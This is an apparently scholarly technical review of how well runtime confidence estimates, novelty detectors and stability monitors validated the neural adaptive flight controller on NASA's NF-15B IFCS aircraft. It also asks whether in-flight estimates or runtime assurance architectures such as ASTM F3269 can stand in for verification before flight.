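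Gupta and Schumann built the Confidence Tool into the project's Simulink model and plotted the network's output with its error bar over three runs. In each run, the pilot gave a command at 1.5 seconds. With a healthy aircraft, the network made a small correction for inaccuracies in the controller's model, and the error bar widened while the network adapted, then narrowed. In the other two runs, a control surface stuck when the pilot gave the command, at a different angle each time. The network made a much larger correction, with a much wider error bar. In the worse case, which was close to the limit of stability, the output oscillated widely and confidence was very low.

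The estimates ranked the three runs correctly, from healthy to nearly unstable. But the network's output also grew when a surface stuck, so a monitor that measured only the output's size could have separated the healthy run from the other two without any statistics. The F-15's floating limiter already did something close to this. To provide information the limiter didn't, the Confidence Tool would have to give different readings for two equally large corrections, one right and one wrong, and this was not tested in any of the three runs.

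Gupta and colleagues then moved to the F-15 simulator at Dryden, which computes the aircraft's motion in real time while a pilot flies it from a cockpit. With the simulated aircraft flying at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75, the error bar was narrow at first. It widened substantially after a canard failed and, at about the same time, the pilot began a series of doublets, quick movements of the stick one way and then the other. The network kept adapting during later doublets, but the error bar was much narrower. Gupta and colleagues take this as a clear indication that the network was learning to cope with the failure.

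Their own handling tests make that conclusion less certain. In a Simulink model, they set the canard gain to values between −0.5 and 2, where 1 is normal, and compared the aircraft's response with the network on and off. At the most negative setting, the network noticeably reduced the initial disturbance from the failure. But when the pilot moved the stick immediately afterwards, the aircraft responded the same way with the network on or off. An error bar that narrows over a series of doublets may therefore accurately reflect the uncertainty in the network's weights even though the pilot notices no improvement. The two experiments may have used different canard settings, so these results are a reason to check the claim but do not contradict it.

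Even when the error bar is narrow, the aircraft may not be back to normal. Gupta and colleagues fitted a simple model of pitch response to the healthy aircraft and to the damaged aircraft with a fully trained network. The damaged aircraft was still slower and less heavily damped. The natural frequency fell from 2.9 to 2.02 radians per second, the damping ratio fell from 1.1 to 0.63, and the delay rose from 0.005 to 0.026 seconds.

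### Whether the 2006 stabilator result came from a flight

Jacklin presented the tool's remaining result to a meeting of control engineers in October 2006. A slide labelled "2 Degree Left Stabilator Failure" shows a confidence metric for the pitch axis alongside the controller's errors, with labels marking high confidence on one curve and small control errors on the other. This is the only result that compares the tool's reading with a measure of the controller's performance, since the plots from 2004 and 2005 show only the network's output and its error bar.

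The agreement between the curves is weaker evidence than it looks. The controller's errors also drive the network's learning, so the weights stop changing once the errors are small. Any measure of how much the weights vary will then indicate high confidence, whether or not the weights are right.

The preceding slide is headed "Tested on NASA Dryden IFCS F-15", but the data may not come from a flight test. Bomben and colleagues list locks at +2 and −2 degrees among the failures that a pilot could select, but the pilots flew only three stabilator failures: the surface frozen at its trim position, at −2 degrees from trim and at −4 degrees from trim. The data could come from those flights only if Jacklin left a minus sign off the label.

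Bomben and colleagues describe the aircraft's computers, displays and safety monitors at length and never mention the Confidence Tool, so it probably did not run on board, though it may have processed recorded data on the ground. Soares and Burken, in *A Flight Test Demonstration of On-line Neural Network Applications*, compared data from the IFCS flights with the project's Matlab and Simulink verification tools. The plot most likely shows either a simulated failure or an analysis after landing. Without seeing where the data came from, a reviewer has no good reason to count it as a flight test of the tool.

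### SVDD with a locked stabilator and half an aileron

The West Virginia researchers built their own simulator of the F-15 with the first controller. Liu and colleagues fitted the SVDD boundary to 800 frames of healthy flight and tested it on two ten-second runs of 200 frames each. At frame 100, the left stabilator locked at +3 degrees in one run, and the aircraft lost half of its right aileron in the other.

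In both runs the novelty measure was highest after frame 100. It rose further with the missing aileron, and the data points lay further outside the boundary. Liu and colleagues say this is because the aileron loss was the more substantial damage. They give no independent measure of severity, such as the loss of control power or a pilot's rating, so their ranking is based only on the detector's output.

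Their description makes it hard to judge how severe the stabilator failure was. In Bomben and colleagues' published flight data, the healthy left stabilator trims at 3.3 degrees. If +3 degrees was an absolute position and the simulated aircraft trimmed at a similar angle, the surface would have locked almost where it already was, leaving a detector little to find until the controls moved. If +3 degrees was measured from trim, the failure would have disturbed the aircraft at once. The sharp rise at frame 100 fits the second reading better, but it would also fit the first if the aircraft was manoeuvring.

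Liu and colleagues write that "a large portion" of the data from the aileron run falls outside the boundary. Half of that run comes before the failure. Without a count of the frames after frame 100 that fall outside the boundary, we can't tell whether the detector caught every frame after the failure or missed many of them.

### The stability monitors on the same runs

Liu and colleagues also applied four stability monitors to these data. Each monitor is a "Lyapunov-like" function, built from distances within the DCS network and in its training data, whose value should keep falling as the learning settles. An engineer can watch these four curves instead of several dozen.

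Before the stabilator failure, the four curves had no prominent spikes. All four rose sharply at frame 100 and were close to zero again within about 50 frames. They took longer to settle after the aileron loss. Liu and colleagues do not state how much longer, and the run ended five seconds after the failure, so any recovery longer than that would have been cut off.

The novelty detector's reading stays high for as long as the damage lasts, but the monitors' readings fall as the network learns, because they compare the network with the data it is learning. With both readings, an engineer could tell whether a damaged aircraft's network is still learning or has settled.

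Liu and colleagues go further and conclude that the network had accommodated the failure when the monitors approached zero. The monitors measure only how closely the network represents its training data, so, like the validity index, they cannot detect a wrong target. The researchers would also have needed to plot the aircraft's response to the controls to show that it had recovered.

Liu and colleagues also set no threshold for an alarm, and judged by eye whether there was a "predominant spike". Strictly, any increase in a Lyapunov function would break the condition for stability, but each new frame adds data that the network has not yet learned, so small increases are normal even in healthy flight. A designer who wanted an automatic alarm would have to decide how large a spike must be and how long it may last, and then measure how often healthy manoeuvres exceed those limits. The limits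 would also differ between monitors, because the four functions differ in how strongly they react to different data.

### The validity index

The results for the validity index are reported only in words, without numbers. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* applies the index to two simulated failures with a network that learns in batches, and concludes that its monitoring techniques "supply sufficient evidence for an insightful validation". An engineer cannot tell from this how far the index fell after each failure, how quickly it recovered, or whether it was low when the network's output was wrong.

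Short runs would test this estimate poorly because it changes only when the network finishes a batch. With a buffer of 50 frames and the failure at frame 100 of 200, there would be only two readings after the failure, at frames 150 and 200. Two readings could not show whether trust fell and recovered or just fluctuated. A useful test would run for many more batches and then return the aircraft to a flight condition it had visited before the damage, where the stored corrections would be out of date.

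Schumann and Liu present the validity index and the confidence levels for the sigma-pi network together, but the two apply to different controllers. Comparing a validity index from one controller with an error bar from the other would mix differences in the quality of the estimates with differences in the behaviour of the networks. SVDD could monitor the inputs of either network, but none of the six failures in the table has published readings from both SVDD and the Confidence Tool.

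### What the F-15 did in flight

The 2003 flights with the first controller offer a partial check on the DCS network's learning. The network had to correct the error from the wrong engine nozzles, although the manoeuvres that Williams-Hayes analysed contained no injected failure. In two runs of an automated 15-second manoeuvre, the parameter-identification algorithm estimated corrections of 0.0025 and 0.0024 to the change in pitching moment with angle of attack, more than half the size of the wind-tunnel value. The simulator's response matched the flight data more closely when Williams-Hayes included the estimated corrections.

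The estimates of vertical force were less consistent. The correction for angle of attack was 0.0017 in the first run and 0.0030 in the second, and the correction for the stabilator was −0.0012 and −0.0006. Williams-Hayes had averaged only estimates that passed the validity tests, so values that differed by a factor of nearly two had passed. These corrections were small compared with the wind-tunnel values, so the disagreement would have changed the controller's model only slightly.

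The second controller flew with injected failures in 2006. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a task in which two pilots held formation beside another aircraft while their own aircraft's left stabilator was frozen. The pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Both gave the healthy aircraft a 2 for fine tracking, which meant holding an exact position.

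| Left stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2 degrees from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4 degrees from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The two ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it rocking from side to side. The largest failure, at −4 degrees, produced no such oscillation, so larger failures were not always more dangerous.

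In pilot A's flight with the stabilator frozen at −2 degrees, the network reduced the unwanted roll from a pitch command by about 30 percent near the aircraft's natural frequency, and the pilot found the aircraft less sluggish. But when pilot B followed a turning aircraft through a gun sight at 3 g, the network made the pilot more prone to oscillation in pitch. Pilot B's rating for this tendency, where higher is worse, rose from 2 to 5 with the stabilator frozen at trim and from 2 to 4 at −2 degrees.

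### How the network contributed to the roll oscillation

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes analyzed the oscillation after the flights. They took the network's weights at the end of each formation run, held them constant in a linear model of the aircraft and calculated how it would respond to stick inputs at different frequencies. In the two runs with roll oscillation, but not in the other four, the roll response fell off sharply from about 4 to 5 radians per second. A normal aircraft's roll response does not do this.

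For pilot B's run at −2 degrees, most of this came from one weight in the pitch network, which fed the roll command into the pitch axis and had reached 0.33. When the engineers set the weight to zero in the model, the roll response looked normal, but the aircraft again pitched more when the pilot rolled.

Changing a different weight, in the roll network, could have solved the problem. Moving it from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 restored the roll response with no apparent drawback. The network never made this change because it does not learn when errors are inside the dead zone, and the roll errors stayed there throughout the tracking task, even while the aircraft was oscillating.

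### Could an estimate of network fit have revealed it?

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report no confidence readings for these flights. The estimates' behavior therefore has to be inferred from how they work, and nobody has confirmed that inference by measurement.

An estimate for the roll network would probably have indicated high confidence during the oscillation. The weights were barely moving, so a tool that measured their fluctuation would have detected little. The roll errors were below a threshold that the team had derived from healthy flight, so a tool that used residuals would not have detected anything unusual either. Such a tool misses the same problems as the dead zone because it relies on the same errors.

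The results for the pitch network are less clear. Both pilots had unknowingly learned to move the stick diagonally to hold the damaged aircraft steady. Bosworth, in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, notes that such correlated inputs make learning harder. If pitch and roll commands always rise and fall together, it is impossible to tell from the data how much each contributes to the response. A Bayesian error bar can detect this problem.

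Suppose a network has two inputs, a pitch command and a roll command, each with its own weight. As in the one-weight example, each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.04. If both inputs equal 1 in all ten samples, the data fix the sum of the two weights but hardly constrain their difference. When both inputs are 1 again, the error bar is ±0.41, the same as with one weight. When the roll input is 1 and the pitch input is 0, it is ±1.44. The variance of each weight is 0.50, compared with 0.004 in the one-weight example.

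The error bar on the output would have stayed narrow for as long as the stick moved diagonally. Schumann and Liu's parameter confidence, which is designed to show the variance of the individual weights, might have drawn attention to the weight that fed roll into pitch. The effect in flight would have been weaker than in this example, because real stick movements are never perfectly correlated and the pilots also made other manoeuvres.

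However, even a perfectly determined weight could have caused the oscillation. The pitch network had reduced the pitch error, as it was meant to, but the harm appeared in the other axis with a pilot in the loop. An error bar for each network's output describes how well that output fits its own target, not how three networks, the aircraft and a pilot behave together.

SVDD would not have separated the good runs from the bad ones either. The stabilator was frozen in all six formation runs with the network on, so a detector fitted to healthy flight should have raised an alarm in every one, including the four without roll oscillation.

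A confidence estimate would have been better suited to one flight, in which the stabilator was frozen at trim and the network was on. Pilot A found the aircraft prone to oscillation at first and much better after about 30 seconds. Bomben and colleagues found that the network's weights changed significantly at about that time. A tool that gave low confidence until the weights had settled would have matched the pilot's assessment.

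### Better tracking with a smaller margin

Flights with a destabilized aircraft raise a similar problem. The team multiplied the canard gain by a negative number, which made the canards move the wrong way. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives two safety margins calculated from the recorded response. The gain margin in the table is how far the control loop's strength could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop could tolerate, expressed as an angle.

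| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, network off | Gain margin, network on | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −5.3 dB | −6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.0 | −3.1 dB | −6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | −2.5 dB | −4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | −1.7 dB | −5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° |

The clearest benefit recorded in the flights came at a multiplier of −1.5, where the aircraft would have become unstable after the loop lost 44 percent of its strength with the network on, compared with 18 percent with it off.

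The weights did not settle. When the pilot repeated a frequency sweep, moving the stick back and forth faster and faster, the network kept increasing the strength of the loop. This made the aircraft follow the reference model more closely but brought it nearer to instability at high frequencies. Bosworth explains that the controller does not measure its stability margin, so the network would respond to a loss of margin only once oscillations began.

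An error bar that re-estimated the noise from tracking errors would tend to narrow during this process, because the errors were shrinking. A tool that measured how much the weights moved could reasonably report lower confidence, because they were still changing. The published descriptions do not establish which way the Confidence Tool would have responded. A developer could find out by replaying the recorded weights, inputs and errors through the tool and comparing its output with the margins Bosworth calculated.

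### The rates that the tests did not measure

The three accounts of the Confidence Tool's runs and Liu and colleagues' report give no false-alarm rate, miss rate or measured coverage for the 95 percent error bar. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* discusses the novelty detector's accuracy, and its abstract claims that the detector "effectively filters out transients and detects failures", but the abstract gives no numbers.

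The larger weakness is that the tests include so few unsound networks. A trust estimate misses a fault when the network's output is wrong and no alarm sounds. Injecting a failure into the aircraft tests the estimate only if the network then learns badly, and the researchers describe the networks in the canard and locked-stabilator runs as adapting successfully. Only the worst run in 2004, close to the limit of stability, resembles the event for which a designer would want the alarm.

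The F-15 team tested the floating limiter more directly by injecting sudden hardovers into the network's output. The estimates also need to be tested with injected failures. A developer could stop the network from learning at the moment of damage, reverse the sign of its learning signal or feed it a consistently wrong target, and record whether confidence falls before the aircraft leaves its safe limits.

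The published runs are also too short to support a useful rate. Liu and colleagues' two test runs contain 200 healthy frames in total. Even if none of these frames raised an alarm and the frames were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, which is more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Detecting both failures is equally weak evidence, because a detector that missed 77 percent of failures would still catch both about one time in 20.

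Coverage, or how often the error bar contains the right correction, would have been easier to measure in the simulator than in the air, because a simulator contains the true forces on the damaged aircraft. The right correction cancels the difference between the acceleration those forces cause and the acceleration that the controller's simplified model predicts. An engineer should measure coverage separately for healthy flight, the seconds after the failure and the period after learning settles, because a long healthy stretch would hide poor coverage during adaptation.

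A single ten-second run would not be enough here either. If correlation reduced its 200 samples to the equivalent of ten independent ones, an error bar with an actual coverage of 95 percent would contain all ten in 60 percent of runs. An error bar with an actual coverage of 80 percent would do so in 11 percent of runs, so one run with no misses could not rule it out.

### What to score the estimates against

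Counting misses also requires defining a bad outcome, which the flights show is difficult. When pilot A first flew with the stabilator frozen at trim and without the network, the ratings were 6 for reaching the position and 5 for holding it. On a later flight with the same failure, both ratings were 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes believe the pilots had learned to handle the damaged aircraft. Bomben and colleagues applied a standard formula to the recorded response and predicted an average rating of 8.4, well above the 3 to 6 that the two pilots gave in formation flight.

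A limit on a measurable error avoids this disagreement. *Consistency monitoring of Adaptive Controllers using Bayesian linear regression* describes a later monitor that predicts the adaptive controller's output and computes the probability that the observation error lies within a predefined interval. A developer can check that probability by counting how often the error stays within the interval. When the monitor gives a probability of 90 percent, the error should do so about nine times in ten. The published demonstration is again a simulation. A limit on this error would not have caught the roll oscillation if the errors had stayed within that limit.

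Simulated results also depend on the simulator, and both groups tested their tools on models that their own projects had built. The F-15 project's flights provide some checks. The linear model that Bosworth and Williams-Hayes used predicted the roll caused by a pitch command well, but was less accurate for the pitch caused by a roll command. With the stabilator frozen at trim, the pitch damping ratio was 0.43 in flight and between 0.50 and 0.72 in the simulator. The canard failures were milder in flight than the simulator had predicted. In the 2005 canard run, the Confidence Tool's error bar may therefore have widened in response to a harsher failure than the real aircraft would have experienced.

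Bomben and colleagues add that current standards for aircraft models do not cover the way control surfaces couple pitch with roll. A jammed stabilator or a missing aileron produces this coupling, so simulators may be least reliable for the failures the researchers injected most often.

The floating limiter's behavior is better documented, because pilots flew with it switched on and able to disconnect the network. Bomben and colleagues report no nuisance disconnections with normal piloting technique and a few during aggressive flying. They do not give the number of flight hours, so even here we cannot calculate a false-alarm rate.

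## Whether an estimate made in flight can replace verification before flight

An aviation authority approves an aircraft before it enters service, and so before its software has computed any estimates in flight. Anyone who proposes replacing design-time evidence with those estimates has to explain what the authority would be approving. The engineers who worked on learning flight controls disagreed about this, and few argued for replacing the evidence entirely.

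### Positions on substitution

Jacklin came closest to proposing that in-flight estimates replace verification before flight when he offered monitoring tools as an alternative to narrowing the controller's task. His example of a narrower task is a wings-level button that Cirrus had introduced on its light aircraft. The button can recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch, but it counts as part of the autopilot, which the pilot chooses to use. An adaptive controller that stayed off until the pilot switched it on might also qualify for a less demanding safety category.

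He argues for monitoring because the usual proof that a controller is stable no longer applies once the aircraft is damaged. The proof depends on the matrices A and B, which describe how the aircraft moves and responds, and damage changes both. Even while the proof applies, it does not show how fast the network will learn. Evidence about the healthy aircraft is therefore out of date when the network is needed, and only onboard software can measure the damaged aircraft. NASA had done something similar for the X-38, a prototype crew return vehicle. Software added small movements to the elevator and rudder commands at chosen frequencies and calculated the stability margins from the response. The results agreed well with a detailed simulation.

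Jacklin and colleagues thought a modified Confidence Tool could provide a guaranteed maximum network error. Engineers could then treat the network's error as a disturbance of known size and check before flight, by conventional methods, that the rest of the controller can handle it, without knowing what the network had learned. But this analysis needs a bound fixed in advance, whereas the tool computes a new one at every moment. If the error bar ever grew beyond the size the engineers had assumed, their analysis would no longer cover the aircraft.

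A hard limit on the network's output would put a fixed bound on its behavior and require no statistics. However, in *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007) warn that limits on individual control surfaces might prevent the unusual movements that keep a damaged aircraft flying. They prefer limits on the motion of the whole aircraft.

The West Virginia researchers made a more modest claim, calling runtime monitoring a complementary means of validation for cases where traditional techniques fail or do not apply. Under this approach, engineers still rely on design-time evidence wherever they can produce it. But where traditional techniques have failed, there is little other evidence for the monitor to complement, so the approach does not settle whether monitoring is enough in those cases.

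Under V. Santhanam's position, an estimate made in flight does not need to replace verification before flight. If adaptive software is deterministic, engineers can write requirements for it, test it against them and trace the code back to them, as they would for any other flight software.

### What ordinary verification can establish

Alexander and colleagues accept much of this. They separate a network's "engine", the fixed program that carries out the learning and computes the output, from the rules it learns. The engine is deterministic, and a developer could verify it to level A, the most demanding level in DO-178B. For the second F-15 controller, this would mean showing that the code updates the weights according to the learning law and multiplies them by the right inputs, but not that the controller can fly the aircraft with the resulting weights. They conclude that the developer would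 have verified the implementation without validating the behaviour. They also propose defining adaptive systems as those for which conventional safety arguments could be misleading.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, explains why the same gap causes less trouble in a conventional controller. He writes in *Safety Cases for Adaptive Systems* that DO-178B is "about correctness, not safety". The standard ensures that the code matches a description that other engineers have already analysed for hazards. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, he says that the control algorithm has to be safe and its implementation has to be correct. For a fixed controller, engineers support the claim that the algorithm is safe with stability margins calculated from a model of the aircraft. For a learning controller, Santhanam's argument supports only the claim that the implementation is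 correct.

Testing is also difficult in practice. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, an FAA-sponsored study, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) point out that a tester needs to know the correct output in advance, but after an hour of learning that output depends on an internal state that nobody predicted. They propose confining each learned parameter to a range that engineers can verify. Seven weights with five test values each give 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations, which a simulator could work through, but sixty weights give about 10⁴². Even the smaller set would be an incomplete test, because a controller can be stable at every fixed setting and still become unstable while the settings change. Wilkinson and colleagues say that engineers still lack a method for dividing the learned states into a manageable number of classes.

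Design-time work on a learning network still has some value. In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) examined a research model of an IFCS controller from 2001. They simulated ten seconds of flight 487 times, varying eight gains of the conventional controller and three learning gains. In slightly over half of the runs, an output became "not a number", the code a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result.

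The failures were linked to one roll gain. Fewer than a tenth of the runs succeeded when this gain was between 0.54 and 0.60, but no range of it was safe. The failures stopped when the researchers removed the networks, so they suspected the roll network. They then ran a model checker, a program that explores a system's possible states, on that network's code. The checker had run out of memory on the whole controller, but on the roll network alone it traced the fault to a value that the code passed to an exponential function without checking its size. Limiting that value fixed the problem.

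### Why the monitor needs evidence of its own

The same fault could have disabled a runtime monitor. If the network's output is not a number, an error bar computed from it will usually not be a number either. Under the standard rules of computer arithmetic, any test of whether such a value is above, below or equal to a limit comes out false. A monitor that disconnects the network when the error bar exceeds 0.5 would therefore leave it connected, while one that keeps the network connected only if the error bar is at most 0.5 would disconnect it. The two rules are equivalent for every ordinary number, so a reviewer would have to read the code or test this case to find the difference.

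Even a faultless monitor supports a claim about only a single moment, while verification before flight has to cover every flight. Wilkinson and colleagues describe safety assurance as resting on the idea that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. Collecting estimates in flight is a slow way to support such a broad claim. If the estimate stayed within its limit for 1,000 hours, this would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that it exceeds the limit less than about once in 330 hours. It would give no information about the times when the estimate was wrong.

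The authority could approve a rule for acting on the estimates instead of approving each estimate, but the rule would itself need verification before flight. It might require the aircraft to switch to a safe controller whenever confidence falls below a limit. Engineers can examine such a rule before any flight because it covers all of them. To support it, they would need design-time evidence about the monitor and the switch to the safe controller, so they would still be doing verification, but on a different part of the system.

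That evidence would also have to cover the estimate's assumptions. In the one-weight example, a Bayesian error bar with a fixed noise variance keeps narrowing after damage has made the output wrong. A developer who verified only that the code computes the formula correctly would make the same mistake with the monitor that Alexander and colleagues describe for the network.

### How often the monitor may miss

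According to Jacklin, certification often calls for a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ for a single system, or for a set of redundant systems that reach that figure jointly. Engineers usually state this target per flight hour. Let r be the rate at which the network learns something unsafe, m the probability that the monitor misses it, and f the probability that the response fails after an alarm. If unsafe learning is catastrophic unless the aircraft responds in time, the rate of catastrophes is

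r[m + (1 − m)f].

Suppose that unsafe learning occurs once in 10,000 hours and the response never fails. The monitor may then miss at most

m = 10⁻⁹/10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵,

or one case in 100,000.

To demonstrate this, a developer could run trials in which the network learns badly and count the misses. If the true miss rate were exactly 10⁻⁵, the probability of no misses in n independent trials would be (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ. It falls to 5 percent when

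n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − 10⁻⁵) ≈ 300,000.

The developer therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a miss to support the claim with 95 percent confidence. A single miss would raise the number to about 474,000.

| Unsafe learning occurs once in | Misses allowed | Trials needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 10,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million hours | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

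The table shows why a developer who uses a monitor still needs evidence about the network. The less the developer knows about how often the network learns badly, the better the monitor has to be. The middle row depends on a claim about the network, and supporting that claim at the same confidence would take about 30,000 hours of representative operation without unsafe learning. That is still far easier than testing the whole system directly, which would take three billion hours without a catastrophe.

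Three hundred thousand trials are manageable in a simulator, adding up to 35 days of simulated flight at ten seconds each. But each trial has to be a case of unsafe learning, and a network that usually adapts well produces few of them. If one injected failure in 50 led to unsafe learning, the developer would need 15 million runs, or nearly five years of simulated flight, which 100 computers working in real time could finish in about 17 days. Sabotaging the learning would produce cases faster, but they might be easier for a monitor to detect than learning that becomes unsafe without sabotage.

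The trials also have to be independent. If the developer simulated 3,000 different failures 100 times each, changing only the sensor noise, the monitor would probably detect or miss the same failures every time. The 300,000 runs might then support a miss rate no lower than about one in 1,000. Because the network and the monitor often use the same data, m also has to be the miss rate in cases where the network has gone wrong. A rate measured on easier cases would be too low.

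More simulated runs cannot make up for an inaccurate simulator. Suppose the simulator leaves out an effect that occurs in one real case in 10,000, and the monitor misses those cases. The real miss rate is then at least ten times the limit, even if the monitor succeeds in every simulated trial. Jacklin therefore treats proving the simulator's fidelity as critical to getting certification credit for simulation.

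Statistical estimates can help with verification before the aircraft flies. *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation* (He, Lee and Davies, 2012) proposes a Bayesian model of an adaptive controller's behavior, with an estimate of how far the model may differ from the system under test. Engineers could use it to direct further simulations to conditions where uncertainty is greatest. Jacklin and colleagues also describe the Confidence Tool as suitable for verification before deployment. Reviewers could then examine and question its results as design-time evidence.

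The remaining term in the formula is f, the probability that the response to an alarm fails. If the response failed once in 1,000 alarms, even a perfect monitor would leave a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour, a hundred times the target.

### Verifying the parts around the network

Runtime assurance is the best answer to these objections because it accepts them and doesn't require proof that the learning controller always behaves well. Engineers instead surround that controller with simpler components that they can verify before flight and that take over when it misbehaves. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. In 2001, Sha applied it to aerospace, with a high-assurance controller protecting a high-performance one, and described the approach as using simplicity to control complexity.

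ASTM International, a standards organization, published its first standard for this architecture in 2017. The current version is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21. Its terms fit the F-15 as follows:

1. The complex function, here the learning controller, computes a command.
2. An input manager checks incoming data before the safety components use them.
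3. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's behaviour or both with limits that engineers set in advance.
4. A switch passes on the complex function's command until the monitor finds a violation. It then passes on the command of a recovery function, here the fallback controller.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the safety components must meet the assurance level that the complex function's task would otherwise require. If a failure of the learning controller could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback all need the highest assurance level. The fallback may perform worse than the network, but it must be safe wherever the network is allowed to operate.

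Suppose, for example, that an aircraft must not bank beyond 60 degrees, and the network can roll it at up to 40 degrees per second. The monitor and switch need 0.1 seconds to react, and the fallback can slow the roll by 80 degrees per second each second. At the fastest roll rate, the aircraft rolls another 4 degrees before the fallback takes over and 10 more before the roll stops, so the monitor must act at 46 degrees of bank or earlier. Engineers can verify these numbers without knowing the network's weights, though they do need to know the fastest roll it can command.

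The developer must then repeat the exercise across the whole operating range, which Nagarajan and colleagues call coverage. At every operating point, the developer needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the developer must add it or prevent the complex function from operating there.

This changes which evidence the developer needs. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) allows for the possibility that the learning component still contains surprises and relies on the architecture, ideally with a formal proof, to keep them from affecting safety. One benefit ASTM lists is being able to upgrade the complex function after certification with little change to the approval. An online-learning network is an extreme case of such a component because it changes throughout every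 flight.

Evidence about the network is still useful. Nagarajan and colleagues, following earlier work by Hook and others, say that a developer can claim partial credit for verification already done on the complex function. In the formula above, this evidence supports a lower value of r. It also matters for routine operation, because a network that often behaved incorrectly would repeatedly cause control to switch to the fallback.

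Runtime assurance does not need a trust estimate, however. The monitor in the example uses only the bank angle. A Bayesian error bar or a validity index might give an earlier warning, but if the safety argument relied on that estimate, the code computing it would have to meet the same assurance level as the switch. The estimate would also depend on the network's weights or error statistics, which count as unassured data. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the group revising the standard was still discussing whether the complex function's output should pass through the input manager before the monitor uses it. It would be simpler to use a trust estimate to request early handovers, which would still have to be safe, and to base the safety argument on a separate monitor of the aircraft's motion.

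Wilkinson and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence more closely. During development, engineers prove that the learning is stable under stated assumptions, and in flight, monitors check whether those assumptions still hold. Wilkinson and colleagues list the Confidence Tool among the techniques for these in-flight checks. Suppose the proof requires the ailerons to keep between 70 and 130 percent of their normal effect. If damage reduces the effect to 50 percent, a suitable monitor can detect that the proof no longer applies and start a recovery. The monitor's task is well defined, but detecting a broken assumption does not provide a new proof for the damaged aircraft.

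### When damage has disabled the fallback

The coverage rule works well for conditions that an operator can avoid. If no fallback is safe above a certain speed, the developer can prohibit use of the network above that speed, but no such restriction can prevent a stabilator from jamming.

In the bank-angle example, suppose damage halves the fallback's ability to slow the roll, so the aircraft needs 20 degrees to stop rolling instead of 10. The monitor still acts at 46 degrees, but the bank reaches 70. Every component has worked as verified, yet the aircraft has passed its limit because the threshold was set for an aircraft that could stop rolling within 10 degrees. Setting the threshold at 36 degrees would allow for this damage, but it would also disengage the network during ordinary manoeuvres that a healthy aircraft can perform safely.

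The coverage rule therefore fails in the cases that justify a learning controller for damaged aircraft, which are those where the fallback cannot handle the damage. The stabilator jam at +8 degrees that Perhinschi and colleagues simulated was such a case, because the aircraft was unstable without a network. If the fallback can handle all the damage that the network is meant to handle, the network may make the aircraft easier to fly, but the aircraft does not need it to survive.

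Adding more fallbacks reduces the problem. A developer could verify one for a jammed stabilator and another for a lost aileron, and ASTM's standard also allows a human to act as the recovery function. But the developer would again have to list failures in advance, which the learning network was supposed to make unnecessary, and a pilot cannot always fly an aircraft that the fallback cannot. Alexander and colleagues assume that some damage is too severe for any controller to handle.

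When the aircraft has damage that the network might handle and the fallback cannot, a low trust estimate does not show which controller should fly. Suppose the network has a 40 percent chance of losing the aircraft and the fallback has a 90 percent chance. A monitor designed for healthy flight would switch to the fallback at a risk far below 40 percent, so it would more than double the chance of losing the aircraft. To choose correctly, the monitor would have to estimate how both controllers would perform on the damaged aircraft, but the Confidence Tool, the validity index and the novelty detector assess only the network or its data.

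Alexander and colleagues suggest a narrower safety claim that avoids part of the dilemma. The developer compares the adaptive controller with a conventional one instead of requiring it to be safe everywhere. The adaptive controller must behave essentially the same wherever the conventional one is safe, but where the conventional one would lose the aircraft, the adaptive one needs to save it only some of the time. The network can then fail on a badly damaged aircraft without increasing the overall risk, since the conventional controller would have lost that aircraft anyway.

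Runtime assurance can support the first half of this claim, but only if the software can determine which situation the aircraft is in. Alexander and colleagues note that sensors generally cannot detect damage directly, so the controller has to infer it from the aircraft's motion. Mistakes in either direction are dangerous, because the software could overestimate the damage and leave a malfunctioning network in control of an aircraft that the fallback could have flown, or underestimate it and switch to a fallback that cannot fly the aircraft.

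Rare mistakes of the first kind could cancel the network's benefit. Suppose damage that the fallback cannot handle occurs once in ten million hours, and the network saves the aircraft every time. The network then prevents 10⁻⁷ losses an hour. Suppose also that unsafe learning occurs once in 10,000 hours on aircraft that the fallback could fly. If the software wrongly kept the network engaged in one of every 1,000 such cases, and each mistake led to a loss, these mistakes would cause 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ losses an hour, as many as the network prevents.

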